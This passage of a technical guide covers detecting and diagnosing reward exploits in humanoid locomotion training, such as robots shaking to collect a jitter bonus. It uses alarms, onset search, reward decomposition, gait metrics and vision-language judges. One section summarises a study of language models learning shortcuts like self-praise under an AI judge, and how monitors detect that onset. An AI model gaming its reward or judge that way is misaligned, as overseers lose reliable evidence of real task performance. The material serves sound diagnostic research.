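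A term that gets close to its maximum early is also worth flagging. The reference walk from the tests before training collects 0.04 per step from the jitter bonus, out of a possible 0.1, so a policy that already averages 0.09 is moving its joints far more than walking requires.

Another alarm goes off when the top 1% of robots by reward, about 40 out of 4,096, travel less far than the average robot. This means the reward favours something other than walking, and training will probably make that behaviour more common. The rollouts from these 40 robots are also the best ones to watch first.

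All three rules produce false alarms. A robot may well learn to stay up before it learns to move, so the survival and posture terms can reach their maximums in a healthy run before distance starts to increase. Comparing these terms with their values in the reference walk removes most of these false alarms, because a good walk also earns nearly all of the survival and posture reward.

A curriculum change can look even more like an exploit. Suppose the commanded speed jumps from 1 to 2 m/s while the robot still walks at 0.9 m/s. Its tracking reward falls to 0.008 per step, and the jitter bonus's share rises from 4% to 83%, almost exactly the figure for shaking, even though the gait hasn't changed. Alarms should therefore compare robots under the same commands and on the same terrain.

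An alarm that never fires may be broken. Bora makes this point about the leg-lift curriculum, which raised the difficulty seven times, as fast as its rate limit allowed, and never refused an increase. A check that always passes gives no information about whether the robot has the skill. An alarm is easy to test by running it on the existing scripted shaking rollouts to see whether it fires.

*PhySA* goes further and uses a similar check to decide which reward terms to edit. When its training metrics stagnate, the system applies a rule to find the part of the gait that lags (the knees, the leg swing or the centre of mass) and modifies the matching reward terms. If it finds none, the reward stays the same until the next phase. Automatic edits during a run can make it harder to find the cause of a problem, because each one changes the reward plotted in later curves.

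### Ranking thousands of robots

Parallel environments allow a statistical check at every iteration. For each robot, the code takes the reward and the fraction of the commanded distance covered in the first five seconds of its latest episode, counting nothing after a fall. It ranks the robots on both quantities and computes the rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a robot's two ranks and n is the number of robots. With 4,096 robots and two unrelated quantities, it would typically stray from zero by only about 0.016, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is far too large to be noise.

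Suppose 10% of the robots walk, 45% shake and 45% stumble, earning about 250, 30 and 9 respectively over five seconds. The walkers earn the most reward and travel farthest, but the shaking robots earn more than the stumbling ones while covering less ground. With tied robots sharing their average rank, the rank correlation between reward and distance is about −0.34. Without the jitter bonus, the same rollouts give a correlation of 1. The top 1% by reward are all walkers, so the alarm on the highest-reward robots would not go off.

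The same calculation for each term shows which terms accompany poor walking, but not whether they cause it. Walking takes more torque than standing, so a torque penalty's contribution to the reward will correlate negatively with distance even when the reward is well designed.

Fast commands and rough terrain make tracking harder, so robots should be compared only with others given similar commands and terrain. Rudin and colleagues keep a terrain level for each robot and use the distribution of levels to monitor performance during training. After 500 updates, their policy could cross slopes and walk down stairs but needed more training to climb them, a difference that a single average would have hidden. The correlation is also meaningless when nearly all robots behave alike. If every robot shakes, their ranks reflect small accidents, and the problem has to be detected from the task measure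 itself.

### How often to check and when to stop

In a run of 1,000 iterations lasting half an hour, each iteration takes 1.8 seconds. The code can log every iteration but shouldn't act on each one. Checking twenty terms over 1,000 iterations means 20,000 comparisons, so a rule that misfires once in a thousand would produce about 20 false alarms. Requiring the condition to hold for 25 iterations in a row removes most brief fluctuations and delays a real alarm by only 45 seconds.

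Slower checks need their own schedule. *PhySA* calls its external scoring model every 200,000 steps, about 80 seconds, so that the model's reply time of one to three seconds doesn't delay training. At that interval, a half-hour run would get about 22 checks, but the fastest run of Bohlinger and Peters, which reached its target in 46 seconds, would have finished before the first. It is therefore safer to set the interval in iterations than in minutes.

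Scores from the start of training deserve little weight. In a *PhySA* pilot, the model gave near-zero scores to a humanoid that was still falling, which led the policy to learn to sit. *PhySA* then cut the weight of the score to a fifth during early training. An engineer can similarly log alarms from the beginning but wait to act on them until a number of robots survive for several seconds.

After an alarm, the code should save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy and everything else needed to resume training). The engineer can then watch a dozen rollouts, including some with the highest reward. Stopping makes sense if the rollouts show the exploit and training is unlikely to leave it behind. The break-even calculations help judge how likely that is. At a jitter weight of 0.1, a gait of 0.3 m/s can still collect more total reward than shaking if it lasts longer, so waiting is reasonable if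 the robots that still try to walk are surviving longer with each minute of training. At a weight of 0.5, that gait can't collect more than shaking however long it lasts, so waiting is probably pointless.

Even if the engineer lets the current run continue after an alarm, they should always resolve the alarm before using the run's policy as the starting point for longer training on rough terrain.

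### Finding when the exploit took hold

Once the engineer has found the onset, the point at which half of the rollouts show the exploit, they can select a checkpoint from just before it. The tests for cause will require that checkpoint.

The best recent evidence on detecting when reward hacking starts comes from language models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an AI judge's scores plus a known bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could track the average gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. They placed the onset where both measures, after smoothing, had crossed a threshold.

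They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest as an interval. The interval covered steps 91 to 95 in one run and 301 to 443 in another, a difference that a single onset figure would have hidden. Their thresholds for the gap were 16–24% of the largest possible bonus, which would be too low for the jitter bonus because a robot that walks well already gets 40% of it. An average of 0.07 per step is a better threshold, since it corresponds to half the robots shaking while the others stumble or walk.

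Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an AI agent to find the onset without seeing the hidden bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is, and repeatedly narrows the range of steps in which it took hold. Over six runs, the better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, while general coding agents missed by 33 to 70. A monitor that judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, with three examples from each, found nothing in three of the six runs, and giving it access to the score didn't help. A gradual change of style is hard to see in a single answer, and the same may be true of a gradual change of gait in a single video.

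The search is easier for a walking robot. A run of 1,000 iterations with a checkpoint every 50 has 20 checkpoints, and a binary search finds the interval in which the exploit began in about five evaluations. This assumes that the exploit persists once it appears. If evaluation takes only seconds, it is better to test all 20 checkpoints and plot the share of robots that shake. All evaluations must use the same commands and terrain, without exploration noise. To narrow the interval further, the engineer can resume training from the last clean checkpoint and save more often, though the exploit may begin at a different point because the repeated run can differ from the original.

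Wang, Hao and colleagues also found that the model learned shortcuts sooner when they had accompanied good answers early in training. On one dataset, the shortcut most strongly associated with success appeared at step 68 and the one least associated at step 460. Any attempt at walking moves the joints, so a simulated humanoid might likewise learn to exploit a jitter bonus early. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from six runs of one small language model.

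### Re-scoring and removal

The easiest way to find the reward term behind an exploit is to re-score recorded rollouts, or recompute their reward with one term removed. At a jitter weight of 0.1, the discounted return is 11.8 for shaking and 7.1 for stumbling. Without the bonus, the returns are 1.8 and 5.6, so the bonus accounts for shaking's lead.

Removing terms one at a time can miss a problem caused by two terms together. Suppose the reward has two such bonuses, each worth 0.1 for shaking and 0.04 for stumbling. Removing either one leaves shaking ahead, 11.8 to 7.1, so each looks harmless, but removing both puts stumbling ahead. Fifteen terms have 105 pairs, which a computer can test in moments. If the training code clips negative totals, re-scoring has to start from the unclipped terms and then clip the new total.

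Re-scoring existing behaviour shows what a term contributed to its score, but not what the robot would learn without the term. Without the jitter bonus, the hop and the walk both score 96.1, so training could still end in either. The same may have been true of Digit's hop.

Resuming training with the term removed gives stronger evidence of cause, because it changes the reward and lets the policy respond. If training resumes after the robot has learned to shake, the shaking may continue even though the bonus caused it. Without the bonus, shaking and standing both earn 0.018 per step in the constructed reward, so the robot gains nothing by standing still instead. Resuming from a checkpoint saved just before the shaking began avoids this problem. If the robot then learns to walk, but learns to shake in control runs that keep the bonus, the bonus was necessary for the exploit from that starting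 point.

Each version needs several random seeds. Three runs with the bonus and three without, at 100 iterations each, take about 18 minutes at the speed assumed above. The runs without the bonus are needed as controls because resuming can itself change the behaviour. Bora's checkpoints stored the network but not the state of the curriculum. When training resumed, the maximum commanded speed dropped from 1.7 m/s to 1.0 and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations, and the average terrain level fell from 5.6 to 3.5. A policy that improves after resuming may therefore just have an easier task.

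The critic also disturbs training after the removal. It still predicts about 11.8 from shaking, which now returns only 1.8, so actions look worse than they are until the critic's predictions adjust. Training the critic alone for a few iterations should reduce the effect.

Even a clean result applies only to one algorithm, one starting point and one weight. It doesn't show that a smaller bonus would be safe, or that the robot won't exploit another term once this one is removed.

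### A separate value estimate for each term

Shares describe reward already collected, but the algorithm acts on predictions of future reward. Reward decomposition splits those predictions by term. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of term i after action a in state s. The total is then

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Researchers first used this to speed up learning, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) recounts. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as a way to explain single decisions, which *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) calls a local explanation. The usual display is a row of bars for each available action, one bar per term.

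For a robot that could either shake or stumble forward, tracking contributes 1.8 to shaking and 5.6 to stumbling, while the bonus contributes 10.0 to shaking and 1.6 to stumbling. Shaking loses 3.7 on tracking but gains 8.4 on the bonus, so it leads by 4.7. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also divides each bar by when the reward arrives. For stumbling, this would show both terms stopping after 50 steps, which would make it clear that the fall matters as much as the bonus.

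MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the idea to algorithms for continuous actions such as joint commands. Their measure of a term's influence is how much the preferred change of action would differ without it:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

where ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i, and λ is a step size. A large term can have almost no influence if the robot receives it whatever it does. A survival bonus on flat ground might be one. A share can't make this distinction.

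In one of their examples, a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course tended to stand still early in training, much like a timid humanoid, and the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. Gradually raising the weight of that penalty from 0.01 to 1 produced more forward progress early on. In a simulated moon landing, shaping terms for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, which the researchers interpreted as possible over-reliance on shaping.

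The estimates are limited as evidence of cause because they describe the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights doesn't show what a policy would do after training on them. The estimates can also be wrong. In the landing task, the predicted value of a crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. A simple version of the method learned worse than the ordinary algorithm and matched it only after the researchers added a technique for reconciling conflicting updates. On one four-legged task, rare early terminations caused large errors, which is a concern for walking robots that seldom fall.

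PPO, the usual choice for walking, fits the method less well because it relies partly on observed rewards and its critic doesn't evaluate individual actions. A critic with one output per reward term would still give a separate advantage for each term, and these add up to the usual advantage. If most of the positive advantage on shaking actions comes from the jitter bonus, the bonus is the main reason the current update makes shaking more likely. If the code clips the total reward at zero, the separate advantages no longer add up to the usual one unless the code records the amount that clipping adds as another term.

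### Giving the numbers to a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the reading of such logs. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each and kept the reward whose policy had the best task score. GPT-4 then received the values of every reward term, recorded at regular intervals during training, with each term's maximum, mean and minimum, along with the task score and episode length. It used these to write the next 16 rewards.

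The instructions included rules for interpreting the numbers. If success stayed near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. It should rescale, rewrite or discard any term that barely changed during training, and bring any term much larger than the others into range. The rule about unchanging terms is meant to catch terms that training can't improve, but a jitter bonus that reaches its maximum in the first few iterations would also appear as a flat line. Giving the model only the task score as feedback lowered the average result by 28.6% on a set of simulated robot tasks that included a running humanoid.

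Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, object that different failures can look the same in these statistics. Under the constructed reward, for example, a robot that shakes its arms and one that shakes its legs both collect 0.018 from tracking and 0.1 from the bonus, but exempting the arms from the bonus would stop only the arm-shaking. In the paper's own example, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a goal. Under *Eureka*'s rewards it threw or kicked the package instead, and the system did not correct this using the statistics.

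They added a vision-language model's analysis of the rollout videos. Across four humanoid tasks, their method scored higher than *Eureka* on agreement with the instructions (0.70 against 0.47) but had a lower success rate (0.42 against 0.52). In a test on two tasks, including the package task, adding the video analysis raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.82. Another AI model judged agreement, also from video, so a mistake common to both models would go unnoticed, though the evidence that the package was thrown doesn't depend on that judgment.

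*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* casts some doubt on how much per-term numbers help a language model. It tested the effect of switching on 30 design choices in several reward-writing systems. Four clearly improved results, including summarised feedback and scoring by task success, but feedback on individual terms was not one of them. This doesn't directly contradict the 28.6%, because the nine tasks used robot arms and simple simulated bodies, with no humanoid, and the language models were three years newer than *Eureka*'s. Another of the four helpful choices was to keep the checkpoint with the highest return under its own reward. In a run where the policy exploits a jitter bonus, this would keep the checkpoint that exploits the bonus best.

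## Checking whether recorded rollouts show a walk

A hop and a walk can earn almost the same reward from every term, so telling them apart requires recording the motion. The engineer loads a checkpoint, runs the policy under controlled conditions, and stores the joint angles, joint speeds and torques, the path of the torso, and the position and contact force of each foot. Simulating a few hundred robots for twelve seconds each is enough, and takes under a minute at the speed of the half-hour training run.

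### The replay

The policy should run without exploration noise, a procedure called deterministic replay. The robots still need different starting poses, stride phases and floor friction. Otherwise they would all move in nearly the same way, and 256 rollouts would provide little more information than one. Drawing these conditions once and storing them lets the engineer test later checkpoints under exactly the same conditions.

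Each robot keeps one fixed command for the whole rollout. A reasonable set is zero, 0.15, 0.5 and 1 m/s forwards, 0.5 m/s backwards, 0.3 m/s sideways, and a turn on the spot. The zero command exposes drift. The 0.15 m/s command matters because a robot that ignores it loses little of the tracking reward. Backward commands can expose faults that the other commands miss. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a Unitree G1 with simulated gravity tilted to help it walk. Early in training, the robot repeatedly had both feet off the ground at once, but only under slow backward commands.

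Fixed commands also make two checkpoints easier to compare. *AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026), which describes an NVIDIA workflow for training and testing humanoids, reports how closely a G1 tracked its commanded forward speed. The average error was 0.070 m/s in a scripted 50-second test and 0.142 m/s under random commands. The lower average doesn't mean better walking, because the commands were different. Over ten random runs, the standard deviation was 0.019 m/s, and it fell to 0.003 m/s only when the runs lasted 500 seconds. A short random test could therefore easily miss a change of 0.02 m/s between checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues also keep the random test to check robustness.

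The measures below apply to every robot, but nobody will watch hundreds of videos, so reviewers need a sample. For each command, 24 videos might cover the four robots with the highest reward, four near the median and sixteen chosen at random. The top four show the motion that training is most likely to spread, and the median four show what is typical. The random sixteen give only a rough idea of how common a fault is. If a tenth of the robots shake, there is about a 19% chance that none of the sixteen random videos will show it, and getting that chance below 5% takes 29 random videos.

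If the reward includes a bonus for joint motion (a jitter bonus), a second replay with exploration noise switched on is also useful. PPO usually learns the size of this noise, and the jitter bonus favours larger noise. The robot could then collect the bonus by shaking randomly, even if its noise-free policy only stands. In that case, the jitter bonus would be much higher in the replay with noise than in the one without. This exploit is inferred from how PPO works, not taken from a recorded case.

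### Seven measures

In the table, d is the distance travelled, T the duration, Δt the time between samples, c the commanded speed and u the commanded direction. A foot counts as unloaded when it carries less than 1 newton.

| Measure | Formula | Motion it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | (final position − starting position)·u / (cT) | Standing, walking in circles |
| Alternation | Landings that follow a landing of the other foot, divided by all landings after the first | Hopping on one foot or both |
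| Foot height | Highest point of the sole in each swing while the foot is unloaded | Shuffling, tipping onto the toe |
| Slip | Σ‖horizontal foot velocity‖Δt while the foot is loaded, averaged over the feet, divided by d | Sliding |
| Time at joint limits | Share of samples within 1° of a limit, for the worst joint | Twisted postures |
| Energy per metre | Σ max(τq̇, 0)Δt over all joints, divided by d | Wasted effort |
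| High-frequency share | Power of the joint velocity above 5 Hz, divided by its total power, for the worst joint | Shaking |

Measuring displacement in world coordinates exposes a robot that walks in circles. Discarding the first two seconds excludes the time a robot spends speeding up from a stand. On the real Digit, van Marum and colleagues instead started and ended each trial at a standstill, assuming that speeding up and slowing down cancel out. To measure drift while turning on the spot, they started the robot in a circle two feet across and measured how far outside it the furthest foot ended up. The manufacturer's controller drifted by up to 2 metres in 30 seconds.

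The alternation score should count two landings within 0.1 seconds as one landing on both feet, so that a two-footed hop scores zero even if one foot touches down slightly early. A robot with no landings fails outright. Other symmetry scores miss some of these cases. Choi and colleagues divide the shorter average stance time of the two feet by the longer, which detects a limp but gives a two-footed hop a perfect score of 1. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) compares each joint's action with that of its mirror-image joint half a stride later. This penalizes a hop but gives a perfect score to a robot standing completely still in a symmetrical pose.

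Foot contact is best detected from force rather than height. For some of its four-legged robots, *ROOT* treats a foot as touching the ground when it is less than 5 cm up. Under this rule, a humanoid that lifts its feet by 3 cm would never appear to take a step. If the rule finds contact for fewer than half of the feet, *ROOT* instead treats a foot as touching the ground when it is in the lowest 30% of its own height range. This second rule would register false foot contacts for the humanoid that slid on its hips with both feet in the air.

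A slip metric with a speed threshold can miss a slow slide. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) counts the share of frames in which a foot is within 2.5 mm of the ground and moves sideways or forwards faster than 0.30 m/s. A robot that glides at a steady 0.25 m/s has no such frames. Dividing the slip distance by the distance travelled gives about 1 for a glide at any speed. Even a good walk scores slightly above zero on this ratio, because a foot rolling from heel to toe moves a little while it bears weight.

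Energy per metre has no useful value for a robot that goes nowhere. Choi and colleagues exclude episodes in which the robot travels less than 0.5 metres and report the share of stuck robots separately. Without that share, a policy that leaves half the robots shaking on the spot could look as energy-efficient as one that gets them all walking. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) likewise computes energy, joint acceleration and foot clearance only for robots that finish a 10-metre course, and also reports the success rate.

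Energy use per metre depends on how energy is defined and how fast the robot walks. From Choi and colleagues' figures, their baseline G1 did about 107 joules of positive work per metre at a commanded 1 m/s, or 147 joules counting the energy its joints absorbed, as their main measure does. At 2 m/s, the positive work rises to 138 joules per metre, so a policy that walks more slowly than commanded may look efficient for that reason alone. Choi and colleagues therefore group episodes by actual speed before comparing policies.

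### Separating shaking from stepping

A walking leg repeats its motion about once a second, while a trembling joint may repeat it ten or twenty times. A Fourier transform separates the two by splitting the recorded joint velocity into oscillations of different frequencies. With the average velocity removed, the power at frequency f is

P(f) = |Σ q̇(n)·exp(−2πi·f·nΔt)|²

where q̇(n) is the nth velocity sample and the sum covers the whole recording. Ten seconds of data resolve frequencies 0.1 Hz apart.

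A tremble shows much more clearly in a joint's velocity than in its angle, because an oscillation's peak speed is proportional to its amplitude times its frequency. Suppose a hip swings by 0.3 radians to either side once a second and also trembles by 0.02 radians at 12 Hz. In the joint angle, the tremble has 0.02²/(0.3² + 0.02²), or 0.4%, of the power. In the velocity, the amplitudes of the swing and the tremble are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.24, so the tremble has 39% of the power.

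The recording has to be fast enough to capture oscillations in the joint controller. Fifty samples a second capture frequencies only up to 25 Hz, so a 40 Hz oscillation would show up falsely at 10 Hz. Recording at the physics rate, 200 steps a second on Bora's robot, avoids most of this aliasing. Computing the spectrum of the policy's outputs also helps, since Zhao and colleagues warn that heavy damping in the simulator can hide aggressive commands that would shake a real robot.

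The high-frequency share can also mislead. Footfalls jolt the joints and add some high-frequency power to any walk, and a robot that stands almost still has too little total power for the share to be meaningful. A slow shake at 2 Hz falls below the cutoff, so it has to be detected from displacement and foot contacts. Regular timing doesn't prove that a robot is walking either. *ROOT* computes the entropy of the intervals between strides, −Σp·log₂p, where p is the share of intervals in each bin, and a perfectly steady tremble scores zero, as does a perfectly steady walk.

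### Thresholds and a worked example

Thresholds should come from a known good gait on the same robot, such as an older policy or the manufacturer's controller, under the same commands. If the engineer records a thousand rollouts of that gait and sets each threshold so that 1% of them fail, a good walk will fail at least one of the seven measures no more than 7% of the time. If 5% fail each measure, the overall failure rate could reach 35%.

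The table applies such thresholds to ten-second rollouts with a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The energy of the reference walk is Choi and colleagues' baseline figure, and all the other values are invented. The hop and the trembling slide are the exploits predicted for the constructed reward, and the walk with shaking arms is the predicted ugly gait.

| Measure | Threshold | Reference walk | Hop | Trembling slide | Walk with shaking arms |
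|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | At least 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Alternation | At least 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 | No landings | 0.97 |
| Foot height | At least 3 cm | 6 cm | 7 cm | Never unloaded | 6 cm |
| Slip per metre | At most 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Time at joint limits | At most 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy per metre | At most 150 J | 107 J | 190 J | 240 J | 165 J |
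| High-frequency share | At most 20% | 12% | 16% | 99% | 95% |

All four robots cover 9 metres, so checking distance alone would pass them all. The hop and the slide fail the alternation check. The slide also fails on foot height, slip and spectrum, which together describe its motion well enough that the video is needed only for confirmation.

The walk with shaking arms fails the energy and spectrum checks, but it covers the distance on alternating feet without falling, so it satisfies the task measure and counts as an ugly gait rather than an exploit. If every departure from the reference counted as an exploit, so would gaits like that of the Tien Kung Omni, which won a race with an odd posture. Displacement, foot alternation and falls should determine whether the robot is walking, and the other measures should help explain how it moves.

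### Readings produced by noise

The false foot-height readings of 61–69% in Bora's leg-lift task came from exploration noise of about 40° on the ankle's target angle, compared with about 6° at the hips. Bora measured the height of the foot's centre of mass, which rose as the foot tipped onto its toe. The foot was still carrying about 360 newtons, more than half the weight of the 69 kg robot.

More data would not have helped, because averaging does not remove the bias that noise adds. Noise especially distorts measures based on a peak. Suppose the true height is zero and noise moves each reading up or down independently, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A single reading exceeds 2 cm only 2.3% of the time, but in a swing with twenty readings, the highest exceeds 2 cm 37% of the time.

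Bora's first correction is to report outcomes from deterministic replay, and the second is to count a foot's height only while that foot carries less than 1 newton. The second also protects the numbers logged during training from noise, which rarely takes the whole load off a foot.

### Push tests that start in step

Engineers often test balance by pushing every simulated robot and counting the falls. Bora's first version of this test reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and then pushed them. A push of 0.5 m/s from one side made 88% of the robots fall, but a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side made only 50% fall. The results also suggested that the robot was much weaker on one side than the other.

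The cause was the timing of the push. A walking robot is easier to topple at some moments of its stride than at others, and robots that start together reach the same moment together. Let p(φ) be the chance of a fall when the push arrives at phase φ. The test measured p at a single phase instead of its average over the stride, and adding robots made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

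Bora's correction pushes each robot at a random time within a window of length W. With W set to 1 second, longer than one stride, the left–right difference disappeared and stronger pushes caused more falls. The table shows the corrected rates for 32 robots in each of four directions.

| Push | Falls while walking at 0.6 m/s | Falls while standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
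| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

A window slightly longer than the stride still leaves some bias. If a stride lasts 0.8 seconds, a 1-second window covers a quarter of the phases twice and the rest once, so pushes are twice as likely to arrive at some phases as at others. A window of 0.8 or 1.6 seconds covers every phase equally. Bora proves that the density of pushes at any phase differs from the uniform density by at most 1/W, where W is the window length, so a longer window also reduces the maximum error.

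When a controller withstands stronger pushes better than weaker ones, the effect can also be real. Van Marum and colleagues sometimes saw this with one controller when they pulled a standing Digit robot sideways with a weight on a rope. Stride phase is an unlikely explanation because the robot was standing, but chance could have contributed, since they ran at most five trials per setting. They suspected the cause was the training pushes, which lasted only 20 milliseconds. They trained a new controller with pushes of 200 to 500 milliseconds, and it survived every pull.

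Bora found another mistake in how the code combined the push results. The claim was that the robot survived pushes from every direction, but the code reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. In another direction, 38% of the robots fell. The code should have reported the result for the worst direction.

### A curriculum gate that never refused

A curriculum gate is the test that determines when training gets harder. Bora's leg-lift gate averaged tracking error over joints and time, and it passed a motion in which the lifting hip missed its target by 59°. A short calculation gives the largest miss such a gate can pass.

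Suppose one of J joints misses by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and no other error exceeds ε. The average error is then at most

ρe/J + ε

so a gate with threshold τ passes every miss for which e < J(τ − ε)/ρ. With ten joints, τ = 0.25, ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, this allows misses of up to 7 radians, more than a full turn. No hip can miss by that much, so the gate could not have rejected any failure of a single joint. A rule against falling didn't help, because a robot that keeps both feet on the floor doesn't fall.

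Bora replaces the average error with the largest error at any moment in an episode among the joints that the motion moves, and averages this peak over episodes. The new gate also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing and to reach a minimum height. The engineer should set such thresholds separately for each difficulty level. Bora's requirement that the foot be in the air for half of the swing suits the full-size reference motion, in which the foot is in the air for about 59% of the swing, but the half-size motion could not meet it.

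The old gate had no more effect than a timer. It raised the difficulty every 41 to 44 iterations, close to the maximum allowed rate of about once every 42. Bora therefore recommends logging how many times the gate blocks an increase. One rollout of a scripted robot that keeps both feet on the ground would also test the gate.

### AGILE's diagnostics

Zhao and colleagues built several of these checks into *AGILE*, which runs the same tests in two physics simulators before a policy reaches a real robot. For each joint, *AGILE* reports the root-mean-square acceleration and jerk, violations of the joint limits, and the share of the joint trajectory's energy above 10 Hz. Jerk is especially sensitive to trembling because it grows with the cube of the frequency. The 20 Hz tremble that had 67 times the peak acceleration of a leg swing has about 1,300 times the leg swing's peak jerk.

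The limit check was useful for a G1 that had to walk at different body heights. Policies that consistently violated joint limits in the first simulator reliably failed in the second, so Zhao and colleagues used the limit measurements to fine-tune the policies. The fall rate in the first simulator alone might not have shown the problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained two policies to perform a dance, one of them with a penalty on large changes in output between similar observations. Both worked on the real robot, but the motors oscillated audibly at high frequency under the policy trained without the penalty. The smoothness measures also detected this fault. In 15 simulated rollouts at each noise level, all four measures were lower for the policy trained with the penalty, and the difference grew with sensor noise.

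These results support using the measures to warn of hardware problems, but they are weaker evidence that the measures catch reward exploits, because Zhao and colleagues report no case of a policy that collected reward from a shaping term instead of doing its task. To catch exploits, they advise plotting task metrics beside the reward and recording videos regularly, since plots alone can mislead.

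### An AI model as the viewer

A vision-language model can process far more videos than an engineer can watch. Lee and colleagues built their Reward Design Agent around one such model, GPT-5, and tested the agent on four HumanoidBench tasks: pushing an object, opening a door and walking through, moving a package, and making a basketball layup.

The system splits the written instruction into subtasks and writes eight candidate rewards. It trains a policy on each and records three rollouts per policy. GPT-5 then scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, using images from each rollout and the values of the reward terms, and explains each score. The system keeps the candidate with the highest average, revises the subtasks and the reward to address that candidate's failures, and repeats the cycle five times. The whole search takes 240 to 360 GPU hours per humanoid task.

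In the package task, the alignment score revealed a problem that the success rate missed. The instruction was to stand behind the package, keep contact and push it to the goal, but *Eureka*'s robot threw or kicked it. The Reward Design Agent's early policy leaned on the package with its torso and reached full success with an alignment score of only 0.30. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact, and the system rewrote the reward to scale the forward-motion term by the weaker hand's contact. Alignment later rose to 0.68. A similar change could work for walking, such as giving the tracking reward only while the feet alternate.

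A second model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the final policies followed the instruction. The benchmark's own test measured success. The table lists both as alignment / success.

| Task | Reward Design Agent | *Eureka* | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Package | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.00 |
| Door | 0.17 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.00 |
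| Basketball | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Average | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.16 / 0.05 |

The basketball result casts doubt on the judge, which gave the Reward Design Agent's policies perfect alignment scores even though they never succeeded. The judge was instructed to give the top score only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Without that task, the agent's average lead over *Eureka* shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. Lee and colleagues used different models as guide and judge to reduce bias, but both are OpenAI models that work from images. The system also selects the policy that the guide rates highest, which favours behaviour that the guide overrates and the judge may overrate too.

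*ROOT* compares video ratings with physical measurements more directly. Three vision-language models rated trotting policies for a four-legged robot. One policy got 4.61 out of 5 from the models but only 9.8% on a measure computed from the simulator's state, while another got 4.67 and 86.8%. A third got 3.94 and 0.0%. That measure is a product of several scores, so we can't tell from a low value which score was low. Still, the models gave nearly equal ratings to two policies that differed greatly in at least one of those scores.

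### What video misses

Fast shaking is particularly hard to see in video. A recording at 30 frames a second can represent oscillations only up to 15 Hz. A joint that trembles at 25 Hz appears to move at 5 Hz, about as fast as a hurried shuffle, and one that trembles at exactly 30 Hz appears frozen because every frame shows it in the same position. A small tremble may be invisible at any frame rate, because a rotation of 0.005 radians at the hip moves a foot 0.8 metres away by only 4 mm.

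The vision-language models in Lee and colleagues' tests received much less than that. The guide was given 20 images per query and the judge 50, from episodes of up to 500 steps. If the images were evenly spaced and a step lasted a fiftieth of a second, a 500-step episode gave the guide two images a second and the judge five. Five images a second can't represent motion faster than 2.5 Hz, and a joint shaking at 10 Hz would look motionless in both sets of images. Two images a second are barely enough to follow an ordinary stride. The low image rate matters less for a thrown package, which is visibly out of the robot's hands afterward, than for a jitter bonus.

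Rendering one frame per control step and playing the result at 30 frames a second slows a 50 Hz policy to 60% of its real speed and makes oscillations up to 25 Hz visible in principle. The joint-velocity spectrum is the better test for faster or smaller motion. *ROOT* also tells its models to trust the measurements when they conflict with the description of a video, and the same rule makes sense for a person checking rollouts for shaking.

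## Repairing the reward and testing the repair

Once the engineer has used re-scoring and resumed training to identify the reward term at fault, they can edit that term, change how training treats it, or replace the weighted sum. Smaller changes are worth trying first because larger ones alter more behaviours and leave more to re-test.

### Editing the term

The table shows discounted returns for several edits to the constructed jitter bonus, at a weight of 0.1 and a commanded speed of 1 m/s.

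| Version of the bonus | Stumbling attempt | Shaking | Finished walk | Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.1 | 11.8 | 100.1 | 103.1 |
| Removed | 5.6 | 1.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Capped at the walk's level of joint motion | 7.1 | 5.8 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| Faded to half its weight | 6.4 | 6.8 | 98.1 | 99.6 |
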